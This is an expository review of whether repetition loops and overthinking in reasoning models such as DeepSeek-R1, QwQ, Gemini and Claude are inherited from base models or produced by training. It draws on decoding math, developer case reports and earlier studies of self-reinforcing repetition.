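# Repetition loops and overthinking in reasoning models: inherited from the base model or produced by training?

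## How reasoning models are built, and three explanations for their loops

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are among the best-studied examples. These models solve mathematics and programming problems that earlier models could not, but their chains of thought sometimes repeat until they hit the length limit, keep returning to the same doubt, or run for pages on an easy question. Older language models also fell into repetition. The newer failures could be the same problem in a new setting, or reasoning training could have introduced them. Telling which requires some knowledge of how developers build the models.

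### From text predictor to reasoning model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's weights so that it gives more probability to whichever token actually comes next. The product is a base model. It assigns a probability to a whole passage by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

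$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Every context in this training comes from the corpus, so the network never has to continue its own output, even though it has to do this when it generates text in use.

To generate text, software picks a token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Sampling draws one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the network gives token $i$ a score $u_i$, its probability at temperature $t$ is

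$$p_i=\frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, "Wait" with a score of 2 and "Therefore" with a score of 1. It writes "Wait" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, and every time at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). Greedy decoding therefore turns a mild preference into a fixed rule, which is enough to cause a loop if the same choice keeps coming up.

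A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers usually train it further on pairs of requests and good responses. The result is an instruction-tuned model, whose answers tend to be short.

Long reasoning comes from one of two further kinds of training, or a mixture. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times and a program checks the answers. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a pure case called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. The algorithm then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of its siblings:

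$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 are correct, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely and the text of low-scoring ones less likely. The score applies to the whole attempt, so a pointless double-check in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

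The other method is distillation. A stronger teacher model generates reasoning traces, and a smaller student model learns to predict them token by token. This is the same objective as pretraining, applied to different text. DeepSeek released several small models made this way, and OpenThinker3, which is often used in research on loops, was distilled from QwQ-32B. The full DeepSeek-R1 combines both methods. It was trained first to imitate a few thousand example traces, then with reinforcement learning, then to imitate filtered outputs and ordinary non-reasoning data, and finally with reinforcement learning again.

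A base model's training data can include text written by other models. DeepSeek-AI did not deliberately add synthetic text to its base model's training data, but found that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. More recent developers add such material deliberately. Nearly 17% of the pretraining mixture for the K2 Horizon models, from which the Jais Team built the Arabic-centric models of *Jais 3* (2026), was problem-solving text with explicit reasoning. If a base model of that kind writes "wait, let me check", it may well have learned to do so from the traces of an earlier reasoning model. Comparisons between base and reasoning models are therefore more reliable for older models.

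### Three failures that look alike

In a verbatim loop, a model repeats the same words over and over. For example, a model asked to count the ways of seating six guests might write "So the order matters. So the order matters. So the order matters" until it reaches its length limit. (This example and the next two are invented.)

In a wait spiral, a model repeats the same step, such as rechecking its answer, but words it differently each time. For example, it might write, "The meeting is on Tuesday. Wait, the email said the day after the holiday. The holiday is Monday, so Tuesday. But could the holiday shift? No, it is Monday. Wait, which email was that?"

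A model can overthink without repeating itself. For example, a model asked for 7 + 5 writes 12 at once, then counts it out on a number line, redoes the sum in binary, considers whether the question might be about hours on a clock, and gives 12 as its answer after about six hundred words.

Researchers do not always distinguish loops from overthinking. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to shorten reasoning, uses "overthinking" both for long deliberation over "What is 2 + 3?" and for loops of self-doubt. By contrast, *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) divides outputs that use up their token budget into tight loops, soft loops, and "endless" outputs, in which the model never started repeating text verbatim and was still correcting itself when the budget ran out.

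The choice of measure can hide the difference. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts a response as looping if it has more than 20 self-correction phrases, starts "Step 1" more than once, repeats other step headings, or consists of more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. On problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, Qwen3-8B looped by this measure in 56.8% of responses, and a model trained with a reward for the response as a whole looped in 48.1%. The rates are similar, but Qwen3-8B averaged 0.9 self-correction phrases per response and the other model averaged 25.4. At an average of 0.9, fewer than one response in twenty can contain more than 20 such phrases, so hardly any of Qwen3-8B's loops can have been wait spirals of that length.

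These failures also overlap. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows a trace in which a small OpenThinker3 model keeps re-deriving, in different words, that each pair of letters is in alphabetical order, and then repeats one sentence endlessly. A trace that looks like long deliberation can also be a loop. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) compared several models and found that longer traces contained a larger share of repeated four-token sequences. Manual inspection showed that many of the traces from Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model, were loops.

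Even so, there is little reason to expect one cause for all of them. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) divides loops into repeated digits and repeated statements. Digit loops appeared in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models, while statement loops appeared mostly in reasoning models. A correct explanation of one kind could therefore be wrong about the other. A model that checks 7 + 5 four times and then stops is not stuck in a loop, so a theory of why models cannot leave loops does not explain its repeated checking.

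### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that a weakness inherited from the base model resurfaces. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to list more facts than exist, for instance 25 colours in the Olympic rings. Weaker models repeated earlier items, while stronger ones invented new ones. Within a single output, models tended to give correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeated ones as they ran out of things to say. Ivgi and colleagues regard repetition as a fallback under uncertainty, and a reasoning model stuck on a hard proof is uncertain in much the same way.

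Longer outputs give a model more chances to loop, which strengthens this explanation. If a model has a 1% chance of entering a permanent loop in every thousand tokens, a thousand-token answer will loop 1% of the time and a thirty-thousand-token trace about 26% of the time, with no change in the underlying tendency. However, the same experiments found that more pretraining, more parameters and instruction tuning all moved models away from repetition. Reasoning models have had even more training, so if they loop more than their predecessors, the inherited-weakness explanation holds only if the extra length or harder problems account for the whole increase.

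The rival view is that training creates the behaviour, through either its rewards or its example traces. A reward based on the final answer gives the model no direct reason to stop re-examining a step that is already right. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* reported a result consistent with this explanation. Rewarding each step separately, so that the model could commit to finished steps, cut the looping rate from 48.1% to 26.5%. A student model that imitates a teacher's traces learns to backtrack and restate, whether or not it learns when doing so is useful. Pipis and colleagues think the amount of looping probably depends on how common such cyclic steps are in the training data, which would also explain why many instruction-tuned models loop little.

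People sometimes call the reward explanation "length-rewarding training", which could mean either that the developer rewards length directly or that the developer rewards correct answers and length grows as a side effect. Most recipes for R1-style models do the latter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero got no reward for writing more, yet its responses grew steadily longer during training, and at one point its use of "wait" rose suddenly. Evidence that nobody rewarded length therefore doesn't rule out the reward as a cause. A reward can also favor shorter responses. In S-GRPO, a method that Yue and colleagues describe, a correct answer earns a higher reward the earlier the model stops.

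"Creates" may also be too strong a word. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work suggesting that base models already contain internal directions for backtracking, and that later training mostly changes when the model uses them.

The third explanation combines the other two. Training leads the model into a loop, and an inherited mechanism keeps it there. Duan and colleagues similarly distinguish what triggers a loop from what sustains it. The candidate for the sustaining mechanism dates from at least 2019, when Holtzman, Buys and colleagues reported in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that GPT-2, a base model, gave a phrase a higher probability each time the phrase was repeated. Pipis and colleagues see the same growing confidence in reasoning traces and call it a catalyst, because it would make any loop harder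 to leave, however the loop began.

| Explanation | Base models on the same tasks | Successive training stages | Cures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited weakness | Loop about as often, at equal length and difficulty | No jump once length is held equal | Work on base and reasoning models alike: higher temperature, repetition penalties, a stronger base model |
| Training creates it | Rarely loop, even in long outputs | A jump at the stage responsible: at imitation if the traces are to blame, at reinforcement learning if the rewards are | Changing the traces or rewards removes the loops |
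| Training opens the way in, an inherited mechanism holds | Rarely start a loop, but continue one readily if the prompt already contains it | Loops start more often; the difficulty of leaving them stays the same | Better training means fewer loops start; penalties and randomness help the model leave; each is partial |

The combined explanation is the most plausible on its face, but it is also the hardest to disprove, because evidence for either rival can count as support for half of it. It is useful only if researchers measure entry into loops and escape from them separately. It would be wrong, for example, if reasoning training made loops both easier to enter and harder to leave. Of the three columns, the one on cures provides the weakest evidence. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens the model has already written, so it will break a loop whatever the cause, and its success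 doesn't show where the loop came from.

### Two meanings of "prior"

Those who favour inheritance often say that loops come from the model's prior, meaning the tendencies it has from next-token training. "Prior" can refer to the distribution of human text that the base model learned to approximate, or to the habits of the particular network that learned it, including its errors. People rarely write the same sentence over and over (measured repetition in human text is low), so a loop could come entirely from the network's habits.

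In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 models on text with different amounts of repetition. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, which suggests that the repetition comes at least partly from the training text. But the models amplified it more than tenfold, which the text alone doesn't explain.

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) holds the training text constant instead. The test starts from 96 random pairs of tokens, gives the model only the last two tokens at each step, always takes the most likely next token, and counts how many runs end with a single token repeating forever. Pythia-160m got stuck in 43% of runs and GPT-Neo-125m in 5%, although they are similar in size and were trained on the same corpus. Larger GPT-Neo models most often went to the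 same token as the Pythia models, the line break, but then moved on from it. This suggests that the corpus determines which tokens the runs reach, and something in the network determines whether they stay there. The evidence is only suggestive because the models differ in more than their initial weights. In four of six models, the runs also stopped getting stuck when the window grew to 16 tokens, so we can infer little from the percentages about a reasoning trace thousands of tokens long.

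Human text may still help keep a loop going. Song refrains, spam and machine logs are repetitive, and a passage that has already repeated a phrase ten times is more likely than most to repeat it again. Pipis and colleagues suggest that a few such sequences in pretraining could be enough to teach a model to continue a repetition once it has started. If so, continuing the loop would be consistent with the training text, and the model's only error would be starting to repeat itself.

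## Case reports from developers and users

The developers of the first open reasoning models reported looping in their own models. Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview on 27 November 2024, as Willison noted in *QwQ* (2024). In the model card, the documentation published with a model, Qwen first listed "Endless Repetition" as a limitation. It said that on some complex logical problems the model might keep reasoning repetitively and never reach an answer. Qwen later renamed this limitation "Recursive Reasoning Loops" and described a model that circles through similar lines of thought without converging. Both versions describe semantic loops more than verbatim ones, despite the first heading. In the edited version, Qwen also attributed the behavior to an "attempt at thorough analysis", but gave no evidence for this.

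In January 2025, DeepSeek reported "endless repetition" in the model card for *DeepSeek-R1*, describing DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version made by applying only reinforcement learning to the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. This is the most informative of the early reports because it narrows down the causes. DeepSeek never trained R1-Zero to imitate a set of reasoning traces, so loops can occur without that kind of imitation. The report doesn't show whether the loops came from reinforcement learning or from the base model, because DeepSeek didn't report how often the base model repeated itself on the same problems. R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, which gave it more opportunity to loop.

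To address the problem, DeepSeek trained R1 on example traces before reinforcement learning. This can't have removed it completely, because in the same card DeepSeek tells users of the R1 models to set the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, ideally 0.6, to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs".

### Conflicting advice on temperature

R1's default settings file, DeepSeek's *generation_config.json*, sets the temperature to 0.6. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, it listed two changes to its usage advice, neither of which concerned temperature. NVIDIA's *deepseek r1 0528* reproduces them.

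In the earlier example of a choice between "Wait" and "Therefore", the model picks "Wait" 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.6. If the same choice comes up ten times with the same scores, the probability that it picks "Wait" all ten times is about 18%, compared with 4% at temperature 1. Very high temperatures make the text incoherent because the model picks unlikely tokens more often.

Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly advises users to leave the temperature at 1.0, and warns that lower values may cause "looping or degraded performance", particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. Google therefore warns against using R1's recommended temperature with Gemini 3. The two recommendations don't necessarily conflict, because temperature divides a model's scores and different models can have scores on different scales. The newer Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore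 the temperature setting, according to Schmalbach's *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature*.

Google's warning shows that looping at low temperature was still a concern for reasoning models in 2026. Older base models also loop at low temperature, but this is only weak evidence of a shared origin, because low temperature makes a model's most likely tokens even more likely, whether pretraining or later training made them likely in the first place.

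### Loops in Gemini models

In the summer of 2025, Gemini users posted outputs in which the model repeatedly insulted itself. Logan Kilpatrick of Google called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" (Engadget, *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself*). A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that updates had already partly fixed it (*Google Gemini struggles to write code*).

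Reports continued with later models. In *Gemini3 infinite loop* (2025), a user of the code editor Cursor posted a loop from December of that year that repeated almost word for word: "I'll submit. I'll write. I'll confirm. Done. I'm done." The only change was that "Okay" sometimes replaced "Done". The model seems to have failed to stop when it had nothing left to do, rather than to have been stuck on a hard problem.

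A user in the thread *[Bug] Gemini 3 Pro* later found that Gemini 3.1 also looped, but stopped by itself after five or six rounds. If that is typical, Google made it easier for the model to exit loops but didn't prevent them from starting. But this is one person's impression, and they didn't run both versions on the same prompts.

### A Gemini trace, step by step

The forum user Tommy_Asai, in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, posted a trace short enough to check by hand. The user was running several hundred programming problems through the model at temperature 0. One of them asked for a Java function that flips every binary digit of a number except the first and the last. For a number $n$ with $k$ binary digits, where $k$ is at least 2, the answer is

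$$f(n)=n\oplus(2^{k-1}-2)$$

where $\oplus$ flips the digits of $n$ wherever the second number has a 1. The published part of the trace goes as follows:

1. The model works out that 33554432 ⊕ 33554430 = 67108862. This is correct. The input is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and flipping the middle digits gives 25 ones followed by a zero.
2. It writes "Wait, let's check" and tries 67108863, which is 26 ones in a row. This is a different kind of input, so the check could still reveal an error. The model finds the result correct.
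3. It writes "Wait, let's check" again and tries 67108864, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. **Progress stops here.** This is the first input again with one more zero, and the formula works the same way at every length.
4. It tries 134217727, which is 27 ones, and finds the result correct. This is the second input with one more digit.
5. It moves on to 134217728, a 1 followed by 27 zeros, and continues in this way until it reaches the token limit, having spent 15,356 tokens on reasoning.

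The trace is worded like a wait spiral but shows no doubt. Every completed check succeeds, and the model starts another. This fits poorly with the simple form of the idea that models repeat themselves when they are uncertain, and better with a model that has learned to check its work but not when to stop. But at temperature 0, even a slight preference for "Wait" after "Correct" could produce the whole loop, because each situation looks almost exactly like the last. Tommy_Asai's setting was also the one furthest below Google's recommendation.

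The user saw such loops in 3–5% of requests when sending more than 100 at once. A Google employee couldn't reproduce the problem, but didn't yet have the exact prompt or settings.

### Answer thrashing and wavering in Claude models

The most detailed evidence on causes comes from Anthropic, which can inspect both its models' training data and their internals. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which a model in training swings between two answers. In the published example, the model is calculating the area of a triangle. It reaches −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but keeps writing 48. It corrects the mistake, writes 48 again, and adds, "I keep writing 48 by accident." It then derives 24 once more but gives 48 as its final answer.

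Anthropic often found this behavior on problems where the answer key used for rewards was wrong. In this case, training had rewarded 48, although the correct answer was 24. Anthropic traced which internal features contributed to the model's answer and found one that promoted saying 48. It was active while the model was still reading the problem, so the wrong answer didn't take hold through repetition. The model had apparently memorized 48 in training, and its reasoning kept contradicting it. Among the case reports, this is the strongest evidence that training created the failure.

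Anthropic soon qualified the explanation. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes thrashing in other situations, including on variable names in code. In one example, which hugobowne describes in *Answer Thrashing*, the model tries to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but keeps producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". A wrong answer key doesn't obviously explain this, and Anthropic now suspects that memorized sequences in general can cause thrashing. This weakens the case for blaming reward training, because a model can also memorize sequences in pretraining. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's, and the model usually recovered.

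OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini produced a loop that looks much the same. In *What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?*, lmccall asked it to recommend a tool for mapping the dependencies in a program. The model named Repotoire, wrote that it would move on to another tool, and named Repotoire again, dozens of times. It also wrote "stop looping" and "Reset—use different tool", to no effect. It eventually named a second tool, Depwire, and described it properly, but returned to Repotoire under the next heading. Recognizing a loop is evidently not enough to end it. Each mention of Repotoire may have made the next one more likely, so the cause could still differ from the one in Claude, but nobody has published an internal analysis that would show whether it does.

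Anthropic separately tracks a more common behavior, "sustained uncertainty", in which a model commits to an answer and then changes it at least ten times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has an example in which the model switches between 1/3 and 2/5 thirty times on a probability problem before it settles on one. The model had found two defensible readings of the problem and was weighing which to use, so this wasn't thrashing. The rate never rose above 4% during Opus 5's post-training (the training that follows pretraining), but it exceeded 10% early in Claude Opus 4.8's. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported a lower rate for Mythos 5.1 than for any other model measured. Sustained uncertainty therefore doesn't inevitably increase as reasoning models improve.

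Some repetition also follows from tasks the model can't complete. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to prove an inequality that was unprovable as stated, the model settled on a trivial special case and returned to it 56 times. In another test, a tool that runs commands returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. These attempts included quite different workarounds, so this was more persistence at an impossible task than a loop.

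### What case reports can't settle

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic train their models differently, and models from all five have looped or wavered, so a mistake by one company can't explain the failures. But these reports are weak evidence of how common the failures are. Users post when something goes wrong, and the published percentages aren't directly comparable. Google's figure is a share of all Gemini traffic, Tommy_Asai's is a share of one batch of programming problems, and Anthropic's are shares of training transcripts.

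None of these reports compares a reasoning model with its base model on the same prompts, which would be the most direct test of whether looping is inherited. Outsiders can't run this test on Gemini, GPT or Claude because the companies don't release those base models. Controlled measurements of loop rates come from models with public weights.

The software that runs a model can also cause a loop, or something that looks like one. Developers often require answers in a fixed format such as JSON, and the software can enforce this by blocking any token that would break the format, even the one the model rates most probable. A user in the thread *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3* got "end.end.end" until the tokens ran out, and traced the problem to an enforced format. In *Infinite looping Thinking steps for Gemini 3 APIs*, another user describes a model that kept validating the required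 JSON format in its reasoning and never began its answer. About 30% of that user's requests failed to return usable output. The software may well have caused the first loop, but the second could equally be the model overchecking in response to a complicated instruction.

Faults in handling the reasoning text might also cause loops. Tommy_Asai's trace lacked the label that marks reasoning, so it reached the user as if it were the final answer. In *[Bug] Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks*, the model exposed its reasoning in the same way and then repeated "Done" endlessly. A formatting error might have left the model without a clear signal to stop, or the model itself might have caused both the exposed reasoning and the loop. Another user in Tommy_Asai's thread believed the loops had not existed when Gemini 3 Flash was first released. If so, Google had changed either the model or the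 software around it, and users could not tell which.

Even with open models, users may not be running what the developer released. Hosts often store a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Wiro, which hosts a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, turns this compression on by default and sets the temperature to 0.7 instead of the recommended 0.6. Compression slightly changes the score the model gives each token. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks first, which can start a loop that the original model would have avoided or prevent one it would have entered. To rule out the host's changes as the cause of a loop, a user would have to run the same prompt on the uncompressed weights with the developer's settings.

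## Repetition in language models before reasoning training

For years before the first reasoning models appeared, researchers studied looping in base models under controlled conditions that users reporting a bug can't reproduce. Their experiments show how often loops inherited from a base model should occur, at which settings, and how they should develop.

### Why the likeliest text repeats

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters, write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens from the openings of web documents. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

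| How the next token is chosen | Texts ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human text, for comparison | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that the model gives each token. GPT-2 gave its own greedy text a typical probability of about 0.67 per token, and human text only 0.08. The model gives its loops a higher probability than human writing, so they don't come from a failure to find the most probable text. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is less probable because people avoid stating the obvious. Greedy decoding never picks the surprising words that keep adding new material to human text,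 so the earlier text becomes the best guide to what comes next.

Sampling reduces repetition because it sometimes picks less likely tokens. But a model gives a tiny probability to each of tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, and together these are picked often enough to make the text incoherent. Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, avoids this by drawing only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

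In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia articles, gave it 50-token openings, and had it continue each one for 100 tokens with greedy decoding. On average, 43% of the four-token sequences in a continuation duplicated an earlier one, compared with 0.5% in human text. The 73.66% for GPT-2 is the share of texts that ended in a loop, so the two figures aren't comparable.

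Some of this repetition changed in its details. In one continuation, the model kept writing that a basketball player "was named to" a team, with a new date each time. The Gemini trace in which the model ran the same check on ever longer numbers has much the same form, so loops with changing details didn't first appear in reasoning models.

### Self-reinforcement

Holtzman and colleagues had noticed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it appears. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and gave a model inputs in which each was repeated up to 100 times in a row. After one earlier copy, more than 90% of tokens had a higher probability than at their first appearance. The probabilities rose with further copies and then levelled off. In the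 Wikipedia text used to train the model, only 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

The increase in a sentence's probability after one copy may be justified. Any particular sentence is very unlikely before it first appears, so even a 0.02% chance of an immediate repeat would be a huge increase. The problem is how high the probability climbs after a few copies.

Small differences at that point matter a great deal. If every token in a 20-token sentence has probability $p$ of following the earlier copy, the whole sentence repeats with probability $p^{20}$:

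| Probability per token | Probability of one more copy | Average number of further copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 4.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | about 50 |

If each token in the repeated sentence has probability 0.9, sampling usually ends the loop within one sentence. At 0.999, the loop lasts about a thousand tokens on average, even if the probability stops rising. Greedy decoding would repeat the sentence forever at any of these probabilities, because it always picks the most likely token, and a token with probability 0.9 or higher is always the most likely. The lowest token probability also matters more than the average. If 19 tokens have probability 0.999 and one has 0.5, the chance of repeating the whole sentence is only 0.49.

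In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the probability of repeating a sentence rose faster with each repetition when the sentence was more probable initially. Greedy decoding therefore raises the risk of repetition in two ways, because it produces high-probability sentences and then always takes the most likely continuation.

Newer models show the same self-reinforcement, so later training did not remove it. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested eleven open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on sentences repeated up to 200 times. All the models had instruction tuning, and one was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. By the final repetition, the typical token's odds of continuing the loop ranged from about 400 to 1 in one model to more than 60 million to 1 in another.

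Chen and Wang also showed that nucleus sampling can make a loop inescapable. If p is 0.9 and the next token of the loop has a probability of at least 0.9, that token is the only one the model can choose. By the last ten repetitions, this had happened at every token in 71% to 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model. It never happened with plain sampling. Nucleus sampling still makes loops less likely to start than greedy decoding does.

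Self-reinforcement also occurs in larger models. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested two families of base models, OPT and LLaMA, with up to 65 billion parameters, and found strong self-reinforcement at every size. In one example, repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. When only a few tokens of each sentence stayed the same and the rest varied, the effect grew with model size.

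Yan and colleagues trace this repetition to ordinary text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model has to learn this pattern to predict text well, and larger models learn it better. The same tendency helps a model pick up the format of a few examples in its prompt, so developers wouldn't want to remove it altogether.

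### Training objective, training text or decoding?

Researchers have proposed three main causes of repetition in base models. Welleck and colleagues blame the training objective. Ordinary next-token training, also called likelihood training, doesn't check whether the correct token ranks first or what happens when the model writes a long passage. To test this, they added a penalty for giving probability to a set $C$ of unwanted tokens:

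$$L=-\sum_{c\in C}\log\bigl(1-p(c)\bigr)$$

In the first phase, $C$ contained the tokens already in the context, except for the correct next token. In the second, the model also wrote its own continuations, and the penalty applied to tokens in repeated sequences. Greedy repetition fell from 44.2% to 5.8% on the test set, while perplexity on human text rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Two models can therefore predict human text about equally well but repeat at very different rates, which shows that likelihood training doesn't prevent repetition. The result is weaker evidence that likelihood training causes repetition, since a penalty can reduce repetition whatever its cause.

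They also found that the model's top prediction repeated one of the previous 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word was a repeat only 49% of the time. But even a model with exactly the right probabilities would show such a gap. Suppose that "the", which has already appeared, has a 30% chance of coming next, and 70 new names have a 1% chance each. The model's top prediction would always be "the", even though "the" comes next only 30% of the time.

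Li and colleagues attribute repetitive output to repetition in the training text. They trained models on more and less repetitive text, and in another experiment they hid many of the repeated phrases from the model's attention during training, so that it couldn't use them to predict later words. On Wikipedia text, this reduced the share of repeated word pairs in the model's output from 47.1% to 9.8%. Hiding the same number of random tokens reduced it only to 38.3%.

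This is strong evidence that repetition in human text contributes to looping. However, the repeated phrases were still in the corpus and the model still had to predict them, but it lost practice at copying. The result therefore equally suggests that looping is a side effect of learning to copy. The method also raised perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3, which fits this explanation, since copying presumably helps a model predict words tied to a text's subject.

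Li and colleagues go further and argue that other remedies work because they, too, penalize repetition in the training text. Their evidence is mixed. One remedy, ScaleGrad, discourages every word already in the context. It cut the rate of repeated word pairs from 47.1% to 12.5%. Applying it only to repeated words lowered the rate to 17.5%, and applying it to an equally large random selection of words lowered it to 23.0%. Targeting repetition helped, but the random selection achieved about 70% of the reduction from full ScaleGrad.

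Removing duplicate documents from the training corpus also seems to make little difference. In Vera Zúñiga's test of whether a model ends up repeating a single token, Pythia-410m did so in 45.8% of runs and a version trained on a deduplicated corpus did so in 42.7%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deduplication, because the deduplicated corpus was smaller and the second model was trained on it for about one and a half passes.

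Decoding, the third candidate, has the largest measured effect. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling cut GPT-2's repetition rate from 74% to under 1% without changing its weights. But decoding only selects tokens using the model's probabilities, so it can't explain why repetition is probable.

The three explanations are compatible. Human text makes copying useful for prediction, likelihood training teaches models to copy without discouraging excess, and low-temperature decoding turns that tendency into a loop. A reasoning model inherits the effects of the first two from its base model, and the third applies whenever someone runs it at a low temperature. Researchers therefore don't have to settle the dispute over which matters most before asking whether reasoning models inherit their loops.

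### Repetition when a model runs out of answers

Self-reinforcement is a better explanation of why loops continue than of why they start. The fallback theory of Ivgi and colleagues addresses why they start. Their main test used 95 questions, each with at most 15 correct answers, and prompts that introduced a list of 25. Larger Pythia models repeated fewer items and invented more, even when the prompt omitted the number, which left the model free to stop. From the smaller to the larger models, repeated items fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list, while invented ones rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

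The same change occurred during pretraining. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated items, and with more training it gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Raising the temperature also replaced some repetition with invention, but it reduced the number of correct answers. A model that repeats less may therefore still lack the answer.

The order within a single output (correct answers, then invented ones, then repeats) is weaker evidence that uncertainty causes repetition. Some of that order is unavoidable, because a model can't repeat an item before listing it. The text also gets longer as the model runs out of answers, so there is more earlier text that can reinforce repetition. Ivgi and colleagues created uncertainty through their choice of questions but didn't vary it independently of length. The same problem arises with reasoning models, which write their longest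 traces on the problems that are hardest for them.

Ivgi and colleagues also found that repetition can develop gradually. They had models write biographies of little-known people and measured the ratio of distinct tokens to all tokens. This ratio is typically 0.7 to 0.8 for Wikipedia text, but it fell below 0.5 for the weaker models after about 150 tokens. In one example, the model reworded earlier facts before it began repeating itself verbatim, so semantic repetition followed by a verbatim loop also predates reasoning training.

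### What scale and instruction tuning changed

Li and colleagues found that repetition in OPT models fell sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, then fell more slowly. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Yan and colleagues found strong self-reinforcement in OPT at every size they tested, so the larger models probably repeated less because they started fewer loops, not because they escaped them more easily.

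Whether a loop starts can depend on very few tokens. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of language models with some of their weights removed, found that replacing two tokens near the start of the first repetition with other likely ones could prevent a loop. Better predictions at a few such points could therefore make loops much rarer, even if self-reinforcement stayed as strong.

Instruction tuning reduced repetition more, but only with some datasets. In Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions with mostly short answers, cut the share of repeated word pairs from 47.8% to 15.1%. Fine-tuning on instructions built from Wikipedia text raised it to 54.1%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to Alpaca's less repetitive text, but the length of its answers may also matter. Ivgi and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were more likely to end their output early. If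 some of the improvement came from stopping sooner, training a model to reason at length could undo it.

Severe looping never disappeared in models that don't reason at length, though many instruction-tuned models looped little by the time reasoning models appeared, and Pipis and colleagues describe severe looping as having re-emerged with them. Chen and Wang ran several models at their developers' recommended settings, with a limit of 3,000 new tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model, looped in 7% of responses to prose prompts and 16% of responses to prompts for structured output such as JSON, tables and lists. On the structured prompts, Phi-4-mini looped until the limit in 119 of 360 responses, and Gemma-2-9B did so in only one.

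Temperature also mattered. With plain sampling at temperature 1, the number of Llama responses that looped until the limit fell from 54 of 360 to none, but the model produced only 47% of the items requested, compared with 66% at its recommended settings.

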